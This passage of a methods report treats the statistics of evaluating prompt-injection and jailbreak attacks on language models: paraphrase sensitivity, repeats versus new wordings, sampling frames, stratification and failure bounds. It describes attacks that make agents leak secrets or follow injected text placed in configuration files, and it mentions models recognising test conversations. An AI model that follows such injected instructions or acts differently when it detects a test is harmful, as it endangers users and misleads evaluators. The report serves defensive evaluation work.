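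Rahman and Kim argue that a defender should worry more about an attacker who tries several wordings than about the mean. If the attacker picks wordings at random from the five in the first class and tries each once, the chance of at least one leak is 52% with one wording, 82% with two and 96% with three. With three wordings from the second class, the chance is 42%. These percentages are as uncertain as the means because they come from the same few texts.

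### Why one wording cannot rank a class

The original wording in the second class leaked in 20 out of 20 trials, which gives a Wilson interval of 84% to 100%. None of its five paraphrases had a rate in that range. As with the bank's wording C, the interval applies only to the wording tested, not to the whole class. Four of the five paraphrases never worked, so an evaluator who had started with one of those might have called the whole class harmless.

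Rahman and Kim chose the originals because they were the most effective, so the paraphrases' lower rates are not surprising. Fresh trials of the originals would probably not have revealed that the rest of the class was less effective, since the originals did work. Only testing new wordings could show this.

Testing one wording per class is also an unreliable way to rank the classes. The two originals tie at 100%, but the paraphrases average 52% for the first class and 14% for the second. If an evaluator picked one paraphrase at random from each class and learned its rate exactly, the first class would come out ahead 56% of the time, the two would tie at zero 32% of the time, and the second would come out ahead 12% of the time. Even with all ten paraphrases, the order is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the 38-point difference is about ± 63 points.

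When a comparison uses only one wording, the choice of wording can also determine which model looks safer. In Rahman and Kim's tests, GPT-4o leaked in every trial of one wording, while the smaller GPT-4o mini never did. With another wording, GPT-4o never leaked and GPT-4o mini leaked in 85% of trials.

*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a much larger test, covering 48 configurations of models, defences and reasoning settings. The test placed questions inside documents and checked whether models answered them instead of just carrying out the assigned task, such as translating the document. Models answered plainly worded questions 12% of the time and questions in the most effective attack style 37% of the time. One style increased the rate on translation tasks by an average of 27 percentage points, but it did so in only 30 of the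 48 configurations. Hermon and colleagues conclude that the exact wording and its fit to the task matter more than the name of the attack. A ranking of styles from one model and one task may therefore not hold for another model or task.

### Evidence that wording matters less

Some tests have found almost no effect. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) attacked AI assistants that review proposed changes to software. To test the effect of wording, they placed each of two attacks both in a configuration file, which the assistant treated as instructions from the project's owner, and in the description of the proposed change. They had Claude Opus 4.8 write ten paraphrases for each of the four combinations and ran each paraphrase once against Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 paraphrases in configuration files succeeded and all 20 in descriptions failed, as the original texts had.

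The ten successes are good evidence that wording mattered little on the first route. If the average paraphrase had worked 52% of the time, as in Rahman and Kim's first class, the probability of ten successes out of ten would have been only 0.14%. The failed attempts are weaker evidence, because ten failures out of ten would have happened 22% of the time even if the average paraphrase had worked 14% of the time, as in the second class. A single run per paraphrase also cannot distinguish a failure rate of 0.01% from one of 1%, a difference that matters when estimating rare failures.

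The results may have been so uniform because the attack text was in a configuration file. The assistant gave that file the authority of the project's owner, so the text did not need to be very persuasive. Wording probably matters more when the model has to decide whether a piece of text is a legitimate instruction. Isbarov and colleagues tested only one model and one review set-up for this check, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

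Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) also found small effects in *PentestEval*, but they measured ability rather than failure under attack. They tested how well language models carry out the stages of penetration testing, the authorised search for ways to break into a computer system. For three models, they replaced every prompt template with one paraphrase and compared 24 scores before and after, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average change was 0.032, and 19 of the 24 scores moved by no more than 0.03. The largest change was a drop from 0.41 to 0.25.

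Each of those scores is an average over many tasks, so gains on some tasks can cancel losses on others. Testing one paraphrase per template also gives little information about how bad the worst wording might be. A change of 0.03, or three percentage points, is small relative to a score of 60% but would be three times a failure rate of 1%.

Research on prompt sensitivity predates these attack studies. Sclar and colleagues examined the effect of prompt formatting in 2023, and *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) proposed an index of how much a model's behaviour changes when a prompt is reworded without changing its intent. The most direct challenge is *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring, which can mark a correct answer wrong because its phrasing is unexpected.

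Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 prompt templates for each set. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across templates under rigid scoring. When another language model judged whether the answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Model rankings also became more stable. Human graders largely agreed with the AI judge, so it is unlikely that the judge missed real differences in accuracy.

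This is strong evidence about average accuracy, but results on individual questions were less stable. The human graders checked answers to 300 questions, each asked with all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answers were correct under some templates and incorrect under others. On the hardest science set, that share was 48%. The models always chose their most likely next word, so random sampling does not explain these differences. Changes in individual results can cancel out in an average over many questions, but they cancel out much less when an evaluator tests an attack class with only one or a few texts.

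Grading is also unlikely to explain Rahman and Kim's results. They checked whether the secret appeared in what the agent sent out, so unusual phrasing elsewhere in its answer would not change the grade. Grading is more likely to have affected Angell and colleagues' results. Their AI judge read the request along with the answer, so rewording the request could have changed the grade as well as the model's behaviour. That could account for some of the shifts, but a judge would have to be very inconsistent to produce differences of several factors of ten on its own.

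### When a paraphrase stops being the same attack

A large difference between two wordings is evidence of sensitivity to wording only if both ask for the same thing. Angell and colleagues describe their paraphrases as generally equivalent to the originals, but some of their published examples change the request. In one original, a customer wants to dispute a credit card charge and says this is a way of tricking the shop. The paraphrase leaves out the trick. Another original asks how to confront and beat up a neighbour, and its paraphrase mentions only a physical confrontation. A model might reasonably answer the milder versions more often.

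Slight changes in aim cannot explain every increase. In the gender example, the worst rewrite for Llama-3.1-8B is a close synonym of the original, and its estimated probability was still about 10,000 times higher than the original's. But neither Angell and colleagues' overall results nor their table separates the effect of new words from the effect of a slightly different aim.

A reworded attack must at least keep the original's aim. Yang and colleagues also kept the task, the information supplied, the constraints and the output format the same. Two of them independently reviewed every paraphrase and revised it until both agreed it was equivalent. Paraphrases within an attack class must also keep that class's style or mechanism.

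Two texts with similar wording can have very different rates. Rahman and Kim took one effective text and changed only a label and its one-clause justification. The text leaked in all 10 trials with the original label. Two other labels produced no leaks in 20 trials, and four more produced 10 leaks in 40. When they wrote 13 new pages from scratch, some built around the same labels, none leaked in 130 trials, so in this case the structure of the page mattered as well as the idea behind it.

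The same words can produce different rates in different positions. In Hermon and colleagues' editing tasks, models answered an embedded question 33 percentage points less often, on average, when it appeared inside the document instead of at the beginning, and the rate fell in all 48 configurations. An evaluator who records only an attack's text omits its position, which can matter as much as the wording.

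The evaluator should decide what belongs in a class before seeing which texts work. Otherwise, they may be tempted to discard failed paraphrases as broken copies of the attack while keeping successful ones as true variants. Doing this to Rahman and Kim's second class would remove four of the five paraphrases and raise the average from 14% to 70%. To avoid this, reviewers can check each paraphrase against a written definition without knowing its results, then count every text that meets the definition, including those that never work.

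## Should an evaluator test more wordings or repeat the same ones?

If new wordings take no effort to produce, an evaluator with a fixed number of trials should run each wording once. Repeats make sense when new wordings are hard to produce, or when the evaluator wants to know how often a particular wording works. The right balance depends on how much the wordings in a class differ from one another.

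### The variance of a class mean

Suppose an evaluator draws m wordings at random from an attack class and runs each one r times. Each wording has its own failure rate, and the average of those rates over the class is μ. The evaluator estimates μ as the share of the mr trials that end in failure. The estimate can be wrong because the sampled wordings happen to be more or less effective than the class average, or because the system happens to fail on them more or less often than their failure rates imply.

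A single trial of a randomly chosen wording has a variance of μ(1 − μ). Part of this, τ², is the variance of the failure rates across the class. The rest comes from randomness in the system's output. New wordings average out both parts, but repeats average out only the randomness:

variance of the estimate = τ²/m + [μ(1 − μ) − τ²]/(mr)

The intra-class correlation, ρ, is the share of a trial's variance that comes from the wording, or τ²/[μ(1 − μ)]. Substituting it into the formula gives:

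variance of the estimate = μ(1 − μ)/(mr) × [1 + (r − 1)ρ]

The part before the brackets is the variance the estimate would have if all mr trials were independent. The factor in brackets, called the design effect, is how many times larger the variance is because trials share wordings. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

If ρ is 0, every wording has the same failure rate, so a repeat is as good as a new wording. If ρ is 1, each wording either always causes a failure or never does, so the effective sample size is the number of wordings.

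In the first attack class that Rahman and Kim reworded, five paraphrases, each run ten times, had a mean rate of 52% and a standard deviation of 45 percentage points. μ(1 − μ) is therefore about 0.25 and τ² about 0.20, which makes ρ roughly 0.8. The design effect is 8.3, so the 50 trials give about as much information as six independent ones. Two trials of the same paraphrase would disagree only about one time in ten, compared with half the time for independent trials.

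With the same mean and spread, the formula shows what it would take to estimate the class mean to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence:

| Repeats per wording | Wordings needed | Total trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 96 |
| 2 | 87 | 174 |
| 10 | 80 | 800 |
| Unlimited | 78 | Unlimited |

Even unlimited repeats would save only 18 of the 96 wordings.

Rare failures usually have a much lower ρ, because most of the variance in a rare event is due to chance. Heavy repetition can still make the design effect large. For the bank's five wordings, ρ is about 0.04, but the evaluator ran each wording 1,000 times. The design effect is therefore about 39, and the 5,000 trials give about as much information as 130 independent ones.

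### How to divide a budget

If the total number of trials is fixed and ρ is above zero, the variance is lowest when each wording is tested once. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a different estimate built from prompts and responses. It assumes that independent prompts are freely available.

In practice, someone has to write each wording and check that it belongs to the class. If a wording costs c_w and a trial costs c_t, the total cost is m(c_w + r × c_t). Multiplying this by the variance removes m, and the product is smallest when:

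r = √[(c_w/c_t) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

Suppose a wording costs $20 and a trial costs 5 cents, so one wording costs the same as 400 trials. If ρ is 0.8, the best number of repeats per wording is √(400 × 0.25), or 10. If a language model writes the wordings for $1 each, the best number falls to about two. For the bank's class, where ρ is about 0.04 and a wording costs $20, the best number is about 100.

The table shows what a budget of $2,000 buys at $20 per wording and 5 cents per trial. The standard errors are in percentage points.

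| Repeats per wording | Wordings | Standard error, mean 52%, ρ = 0.8 | Standard error, mean 1%, ρ = 0.038 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 97 | 4.6 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 80 | 5.0 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 28 | 8.4 | 0.37 |

When failures are common and wordings differ greatly, the choice between one and 100 repeats hardly matters. When failures are rare, 100 repeats reduce the standard error by three quarters compared with one, because adding a trial uses much less of the evaluator's budget than adding a wording. But the evaluator has to know ρ to choose well, and five wordings give only a rough estimate of it. If a few wordings in the class almost always work but the sample includes none of them, the estimate of ρ will be too low and the evaluator will run too many repeats.

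Messing tested different allocations on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers. Asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan based on a small pilot test. That plan spent the budget on new questions first and reworded the prompts once the questions ran out. Asking each question once worked well until the questions ran out, but then the error stopped falling. At larger budgets, the pilot-based plan had about half as much error as asking each question once.

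Something other than the attack may be the largest source of variance. In Messing's safety data, differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the wording of the judges' instructions for less than 0.5%. The responses being graded stayed the same, so this is not evidence that rewording an attack has little effect. Using three judges and three versions of the instructions cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design with eight repeats and five versions of the instructions cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

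*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that each additional repeat of a question helps less than the one before. In its example, the success rates of different questions are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which corresponds to a ρ of one third. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, asking it four times reduces it by half, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions instead would halve the variance.

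Miller also warns against making the model's output less random to reduce noise. If a model always gives its most likely answer to a true-or-false question, a success rate of 60% becomes 100% and a rate of 40% becomes 0%. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between questions. An evaluator who did the same with attacks would be testing a different system and could miss occasional failures.

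### When repeats are worth having

Repeats are necessary when the evaluator cares about individual wordings. One trial of each wording can estimate the class mean, but it cannot distinguish a class in which every wording works 10% of the time from one in which a tenth of the wordings always work. An attacker who keeps resending the same wording will eventually succeed if it comes from the first class, but will usually fail if it comes from the second. Repeats are also the only way to measure the worst wording's rate or estimate ρ. To estimate ρ roughly, the evaluator can run some wordings twice and count how often the two outcomes disagree. The expected share of disagreements is 2μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ).

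*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes a method for choosing which prompts to repeat when measuring a system on a fixed list. The method updates its estimates after each response and runs the next trial on the prompt expected to give the most information. In a study of AI judges, it matched the accuracy of equal allocation with 81% to 88% less budget. It covers uncertainty about the listed prompts only, so it does not support claims about other wordings.

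Repeats generally matter more when the target is a fixed list, because the evaluator doesn't have to account for other wordings that might have been chosen. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives the variance when an evaluator samples M items from a benchmark of N. The part due to differences between items is multiplied by 1 − M/N, so it disappears once the test covers every item. The remaining variance comes from randomness in the output, which repeats reduce.

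A few repeats can also help show how precise a score on a fixed list is. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, and estimate the average of all 4,400 outcomes. If the five runs of each task always agree, one run per task gives the exact average, but the evaluator can't learn from single runs whether they agree. With a budget of 1,100 runs, Cheng and colleagues therefore run every task once and a random 220 of them a second time. Few disagreements between the paired runs can justify a narrower interval. In tests on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, their intervals were on average narrower than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The intervals apply only to the listed tasks.

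Repeats can also make it unclear what a published rate refers to. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 harmful prompts and reported four cases in which the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is a rate of 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the four cases are a count of prompts rather than responses.

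Users receive single responses, so the rate per response is closer to what they would experience. Readers cannot calculate it from the card, which does not give the number of harmful responses to each prompt. Dividing 4 by 1,640 gives 0.24%, but that would be correct only if each of the four prompts had produced exactly one harmful response, and according to the card, about half of the responses to one of them were affected. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the rate could be as high as 1.2%, which is what it would be if all five responses to each of the four prompts were harmful.

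### When no trial fails

An evaluator who runs ten randomly chosen wordings 100 times each and sees no failures cannot rule out that a quarter of the wordings in the class work every time. Suppose a share q of the wordings always work and the rest never do. The chance that a random sample of ten includes none that work is (1 − q)^10, which equals 5% when q is 26%. Treating the runs as 1,000 independent trials would instead give an upper bound of 0.3%.

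The class mean could be just as high. For a given mean, a class is most likely to pass this test without a failure if some of its wordings always work and the rest never do. The upper bound on the class mean is therefore 26% if the evaluator assumes nothing about how the rates vary, and 0.3% if every wording has the same rate.

To get a bound between these extremes, the evaluator has to assume a distribution for the failure rates. The beta-binomial model assumes a Beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0% and 100%, with a mean of μ and an intra-class correlation of ρ. The table shows the resulting 95% upper bounds on the class mean for three ways of running 1,000 trials when none produces a failure.

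| ρ | 10 wordings, 100 trials each | 100 wordings, 10 trials each | 1,000 wordings, one trial each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 0.01 | 0.43% | 0.31% | 0.30% |
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 0.43% | 0.30% |
| 0.5 | 5.7% | 1.0% | 0.30% |
| 0.8 | 13% | 1.8% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 26% | 3.0% | 0.30% |

A test without failures provides no information about ρ, because every outcome is the same. An evaluator who repeats wordings must therefore take ρ from other data or accept the bound in the bottom row. Running 1,000 wordings once each avoids this problem because the trials are then independent draws from the class, so the ordinary exact bound holds for any ρ.

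The beta-binomial bounds also depend on the shape of the distribution. With ten wordings and a ρ of 0.1, the bound is 1.3% under the Beta distribution. If about a quarter of the wordings each work 13% of the time and the others never work, ρ is also 0.1, but the class mean is 3.4% and the test still has a 5% chance of producing no failures.

Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula, because the exact interval needs a whole number of independent trials, while the effective sample size is usually a fraction derived from an approximation to the variance. Kaur recommends reporting the exact interval for the nominal number of trials alongside one that models the clustering. If ρ could be substantial, readers should rely on the second interval.

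### Analyses that account for shared wordings

Clustered standard errors are the simplest correction. To compute them, an evaluator sums the deviations from the mean within each cluster, such as all trials of one wording, and then squares each sum. This makes the standard error larger when outcomes within a cluster are positively correlated. For Rahman and Kim's first class, it rises from 7 percentage points to 20.

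Miller recommends clustered standard errors for tests with groups of related questions, such as several questions about the same passage. On DROP, a reading test, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has the same 250 maths problems in ten languages, it was 1.9 times the ordinary one, which corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem.

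The method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it requires a fairly large number of independent clusters. Bowyer and colleagues advise against confidence intervals based on a bell curve when there are fewer than a few hundred data points, and here each wording counts as only one data point. The clustered standard error, like the ordinary one, is zero if no trial fails.

The cluster bootstrap resamples whole wordings with replacement and keeps all the trials of each wording it draws. This can handle skewed data better than assuming a bell curve, but it can only reuse wordings that the evaluator has already tested. If none of them produced a failure, every resample has a mean of zero and the interval contains only zero.

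The bootstrap remains unreliable when only one wording is effective. About a third of the resamples of the bank's data leave out wording E, and those resamples have means of at most 0.4%. No resample can include a wording more effective than E.

A beta-binomial model does not collapse in this way, and it can describe wordings that almost always or almost never work. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, reports a similar pattern on GAIA, a test of AI agents. On most tasks, the agents succeeded in either all of their attempts or none. A beta-binomial model fitted these results better than a binomial model without a separate success rate for each task.

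### Borrowing information from other classes

HiBayES is mainly for fitting hierarchical models, which estimate several levels of the data at once. For attacks, the levels could be trials within wordings, wordings within classes, and classes within the whole test. Keller and colleagues recommend a related method, the generalized linear mixed model, which also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question.

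They give an example of two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. The models answered questions about small tables of data in one task and judged whether arguments were logically valid in the other. Compared with the logic task, results on the table task were more consistent when the same question was repeated but varied more from question to question. Repeats would therefore be less useful for the table task, even though the average scores were the same.

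Hierarchical models are especially useful for classes with few wordings, because they use partial pooling, which moves each class's estimate towards the average of all classes. The less data a class has, the further its estimate moves. In a simple version of the model, the weight on the class's own mean is:

A²/(A² + SE²)

A is the standard deviation of the true means across classes, and SE is the standard error of this class's mean. Suppose five wordings give a class a mean of 52% with a standard error of 20 percentage points, while the average over all classes is 20% and A is 15 points. The class's own mean gets a weight of 36%, so the pooled estimate is 32%, with a standard error of 12 points instead of 20. If 100 wordings tried once each gave the same class mean, its standard error would be about 5 points, its weight 90%, and the pooled estimate 49%.

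Partial pooling reduces error on average if the evaluator had no reason beforehand to expect one class to be more dangerous than another. If one class exploits a weakness that the others don't, pooling will make it look safer than it is. The same happens to an untested or barely tested class, because its estimate comes mostly from the others. An evaluator concerned about a particular class should also report its unpooled result and test more of its wordings.

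The prior can also distort the estimate when failures are rare. In one example, Luettgau and colleagues compare models on ordinary coding and reasoning tests, using priors they describe as mildly informative. The prior for overall performance puts 95% of the probability between about 12% and 88%. On the scale the statistical model uses, a failure rate of 1% is more than four standard deviations from the centre of that prior. With little data, using the same prior for a rare failure rate would pull the estimate sharply upwards. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the priors before fitting the model, which would reveal the mismatch.

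When different wordings are near-copies of one another, they shouldn't be counted as independent samples. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) grouped the prompts from four attack sets by similarity of meaning. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The paper's hierarchical model gives each group equal weight and estimates the number of groups from the data. It predicted held-out results better than models that ignored the groups.

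Their model assumes that all prompts in a group have the same success rate, but Rahman and Kim's paraphrases clearly had different rates. Its intervals also describe the average over the groups in the test set and don't account for groups the test set missed. To make a claim about the whole class, an evaluator who generates 1,000 wordings from 20 templates should treat the 20 templates as the sample, and would learn more from new templates than from another 1,000 wordings of the same ones.

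## Should variants be drawn at random or by attack style?

An evaluator should usually sort attacks into classes by style, then draw wordings at random within each class. Random draws let the evaluator generalize the measured rate to untested attacks. Sorting by class can make the same number of trials far more informative, but it requires knowing how common each class is, and evaluators often have to guess this for attacks.

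### Where the attacks come from

A random sample needs a sampling frame, which is a list of the target population or a generator that produces its members with known probabilities. Random draws from a file of 500 attacks represent that file, but whether they also represent a wider population depends on how the attacks were collected.

Real traffic is the best source to sample from for claims about ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, drew user messages uniformly from recent ChatGPT conversations. They kept each conversation up to that message and had a newer OpenAI model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

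They compared this traffic sample with production prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. For misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the traffic sample predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%. For GPT-5.4, however, the traffic sample was no more accurate overall than the simplest forecast, that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

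A good frame also doesn't help if the trials differ from real use. In the largest error for GPT-5.4, a behaviour forecast to occur 1.7 times per 100,000 occurred 35.2 times per 100,000. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Their sampling frame also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to share their data. It can go out of date too, because misbehaviour rates often varied more over one model's deployment than between successive models.

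Ordinary traffic is an inefficient source of attacks. At the bank, a random sample of 10,000 requests would contain on average only one attack of the tested class. The bank could draw from a log of detected attacks instead, but that log would omit the attacks nobody noticed, which may include many of the successful ones.

Outside evaluators rarely have access to private traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average. For six kinds of misbehaviour linked to tool use and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat conversations are mostly short, and in about 67% of those sampled, the user had written no more than two messages.

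Public test sets reflect their builders' choices. According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), the makers of HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, condensed the usage policies of large AI companies into guidelines and wrote requests that would break laws or norms. The makers of WildJailbreak had language models rewrite harmful requests using two to seven randomly chosen tactics that real users had tried. Choosing tactics at random does not reproduce how often attackers use each one.

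Developers also build test sets from their models' past failures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for challenging prompts and representative prompts. OpenAI built the challenging set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it warns that error rates on this set do not represent average traffic.

The mix of paraphrases a language model writes depends on the model and its instructions, so a sample of them represents only that model's output under those instructions. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write five paraphrases of each of 60 attack templates, and lists the dependence on one generator as a threat to validity. A model can also leave gaps in the sample by refusing to paraphrase the most dangerous requests, as Grok-3 did with Angell and colleagues' requests about biological hazards.

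### How far test sets are from real requests

Kaur compared the test prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. On average, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. The scores were 0.18 versus 0.057 for wording, and 0.19 versus 0.055 for meaning, which a neural network compared. The two test sets also differed from each other about as much as they differed from the real requests.

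This comparison covers ordinary use only. A set of attacks should differ from everyday questions and could still be close to what real attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing test sets. Rahman and Kim's tests showed that similarity of text is only a rough guide to failure rates.

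Kaur also argues, without relying on measurements, that a clean result on a test set places no limit on the failure rate in traffic unless the evaluator assumes some link between the test set and traffic. Suppose all of a system's failures come from one kind of request that is almost absent from the test set but common in traffic. The system could pass the test cleanly and still fail on most real requests.

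One such assumption is a limit on how much more common any kind of request is in traffic than in the population the test draws from. If no kind is more than 20 times as common, the failure rate in traffic is at most 20 times the rate in that population. If 520 random trials produce no failures, the upper bound is 0.57% for the test population and therefore 11.5% for traffic. Evaluators can seldom justify any particular limit for attacks.

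Test sets can also be easy to recognise, which matters if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones.

### Sampling each class separately

In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the target population into strata, draws a random sample from each, and weights the results by each stratum's share of the population. If stratum h has share W_h and the evaluator observes a failure rate of p̂_h in n_h trials, the estimate of the overall rate is:

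p̂ = Σ W_h × p̂_h

For independent trials, its variance is:

Σ W_h² × p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h

The strata can be attack classes, topics or anything else the evaluator knows before running the trial. Poorly chosen strata make the estimate less precise but not invalid. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai et al., 2026) sorted models' answers by the models' stated confidence. That confidence was often badly wrong, but the estimates of accuracy remained unbiased because the sampling within each stratum was random.

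The evaluator must then divide the trials among the strata. Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the trials as it has of the population. Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, gives the lowest variance for a fixed number of trials. *TS-Neyman* (2026) states the rule as stratum size times the standard deviation within the stratum:

n_h is proportional to W_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h))

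Suppose the failure rate is 1% for 5% of traffic and 0.001% for the other 95%. The overall rate is 0.051%, and almost all of it comes from the risky 5%. The table shows what 10,000 trials achieve.

| Method | Trials in the risky 5% | Trials in the other 95% | Standard error, percentage points | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 500 | about 9,500 | 0.0226 | none |
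| Proportional allocation | 500 | 9,500 | 0.0225 | 1% |
| Equal allocation | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.0082 | 7.5-fold |
| Neyman allocation | 6,235 | 3,765 | 0.0080 | 8-fold |

A simple random sample would need about 80,000 trials to match the precision of Neyman allocation. Proportional allocation barely helps because it only removes the uncertainty about how many trials land in the risky stratum. Most of the variance comes from observing only about five failures, compared with about 62 under Neyman allocation.

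The gain depends on how much the strata differ. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsens are about twice as likely to contain problems. Those conversations may be a useful place to look for failures, but Neyman allocation can reduce the variance by at most 3% if one stratum fails only twice as often as the rest. The gains were also modest in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), which measured scores on ordinary test questions. Equal and proportional allocation each cut the mean squared error by about 9%, and approximate Neyman allocation by about 16%.

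Neyman allocation is also designed to estimate a rate, not to bound one. In the example, the 3,765 trials in the large stratum would almost certainly produce no failures, which would bound that stratum's rate only at about 0.1%. A simple way to bound the overall rate is to bound each stratum at 97.5% confidence and add the weighted bounds. With 62 failures in the risky stratum and none in the other, the overall bound is 0.157%, compared with 0.105% for a simple random sample with five failures in 10,000 trials. Moving trials to the large stratum helps, but with 2,500 trials in the risky stratum and 7,500 in the other, the bound is still about 0.12%.

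### Learning the rates from a pilot

Neyman allocation requires knowing the failure rates that the test is supposed to measure. An evaluator can estimate them by running a small pilot in every stratum, then use the estimates to divide the remaining trials among the strata.

If a stratum has no failures in the pilot, its estimated variance is zero and the formula gives it no further trials. Anything the pilot missed there would then stay hidden. Choi and colleagues avoid this by adding half a failure and half a success to each stratum's results. After x failures in m pilot trials, the rate used for planning is:

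(x + 1/2)/(m + 1)

This correction keeps every stratum in the test, but it can erase most of the benefit of stratifying. Choi and colleagues used pilots of ten trials per stratum. In the traffic example, pilots of that size would produce no failures in either stratum 90% of the time. The formula would then give both strata the same estimated risk and divide the remaining trials in proportion to stratum size, which is hardly better than not stratifying.

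With 500 pilot trials in each stratum, the risky stratum would typically show five failures and the safer one none. The correction would put the safer stratum's rate at 0.1%, 100 times its true value, so only about 15% of the remaining 9,000 trials would go to the risky stratum. The variance would be about 2.6 times lower than with a simple random sample of 10,000 trials, instead of eight times lower.

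That figure excludes the pilot's results. The number of later trials in each stratum depends on those results, so simply pooling the two rounds can bias the estimate. Choi and colleagues use the pilot results only for the items the pilot tested and estimate the rest from the second round, so in a large population the pilot has almost no weight.

Equal allocation without a pilot works much better in this example, but it would be a poor general rule. When Choi and colleagues estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on a set of exam questions from 200 checked answers, the typical error was 4.6 percentage points with equal allocation and 2.5 with proportional allocation. Most answers were in one or two large strata, so equal allocation used too many checks on the small ones. Equal allocation helps when the evaluator has good reason to think that a small stratum produces most of the failures, for example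 from results on an earlier version of the system.

### What a claim about each class costs

Stratified sampling can estimate an overall rate from few trials in each class, but only a class's own trials can support a claim about that class. If an evaluator tests ten attack classes with 30 independent trials each and sees no failures, the upper bound on each class's failure rate is 9.5%. Maiorano tested each category of attack with only two to six original texts. If those texts had been random draws from their categories, seeing no failures would have given an upper bound of 78% with two texts and 39% with six.

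Each of the ten bounds has up to a 5% chance of being too low. If the classes are independent, the chance that at least one bound is too low can be as high as 40%. To be 95% confident that all ten hold, the evaluator can divide the 5% by ten and calculate each bound at 99.5% confidence. This is the Bonferroni correction, and it raises each bound from 9.5% to 16%. Lowering all ten bounds to 1% with the correction would take 528 clean trials per class, or 5,280 in total.

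The correction is needed when the bounds will be used separately, for example to decide which classes need no more work. The single claim that no class fails more than 9.5% of the time does not need it. That claim uses the highest of the ten ordinary bounds, so it can be wrong only if the bound for the worst class is too low, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

Pooling the 300 clean trials gives an upper bound of 1% on the average failure rate across the classes. This holds only if each class's share of the trials matches its share of the target population, so here each class would have to account for a tenth of real attacks. If one class made up 90% of them, the overall rate would depend mostly on that class, which has only 30 trials, and the same data would be compatible with an overall rate of 8.6%. Even when the shares match, one class could fail 9.5% of the time while the average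 stays below 1%.

### Choosing the weights

A company can count how much of its ordinary traffic concerns each topic, but its weights for attack classes are judgments about what attackers will do, because it can't count next year's attacks.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) review 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and recommend weighting failure rates by how common each kind of request is in real use. They show that two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in implied risk once the weights are included. They also criticise HarmBench for reporting one attack success rate across very different kinds of harm. Treating all test items equally weights each category by the number of items the designers wrote for it.

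Attackers can also adapt to the system's weaknesses. Suppose the bank faces four classes of attack that make up 60%, 25%, 13% and 2% of the total and succeed 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 6% of the time, respectively. The weighted average success rate is 0.3%. If half of all attackers switch to the fourth class, the average rises to 3.1% even though the assistant hasn't changed. If all of them switch, it rises to 6%.

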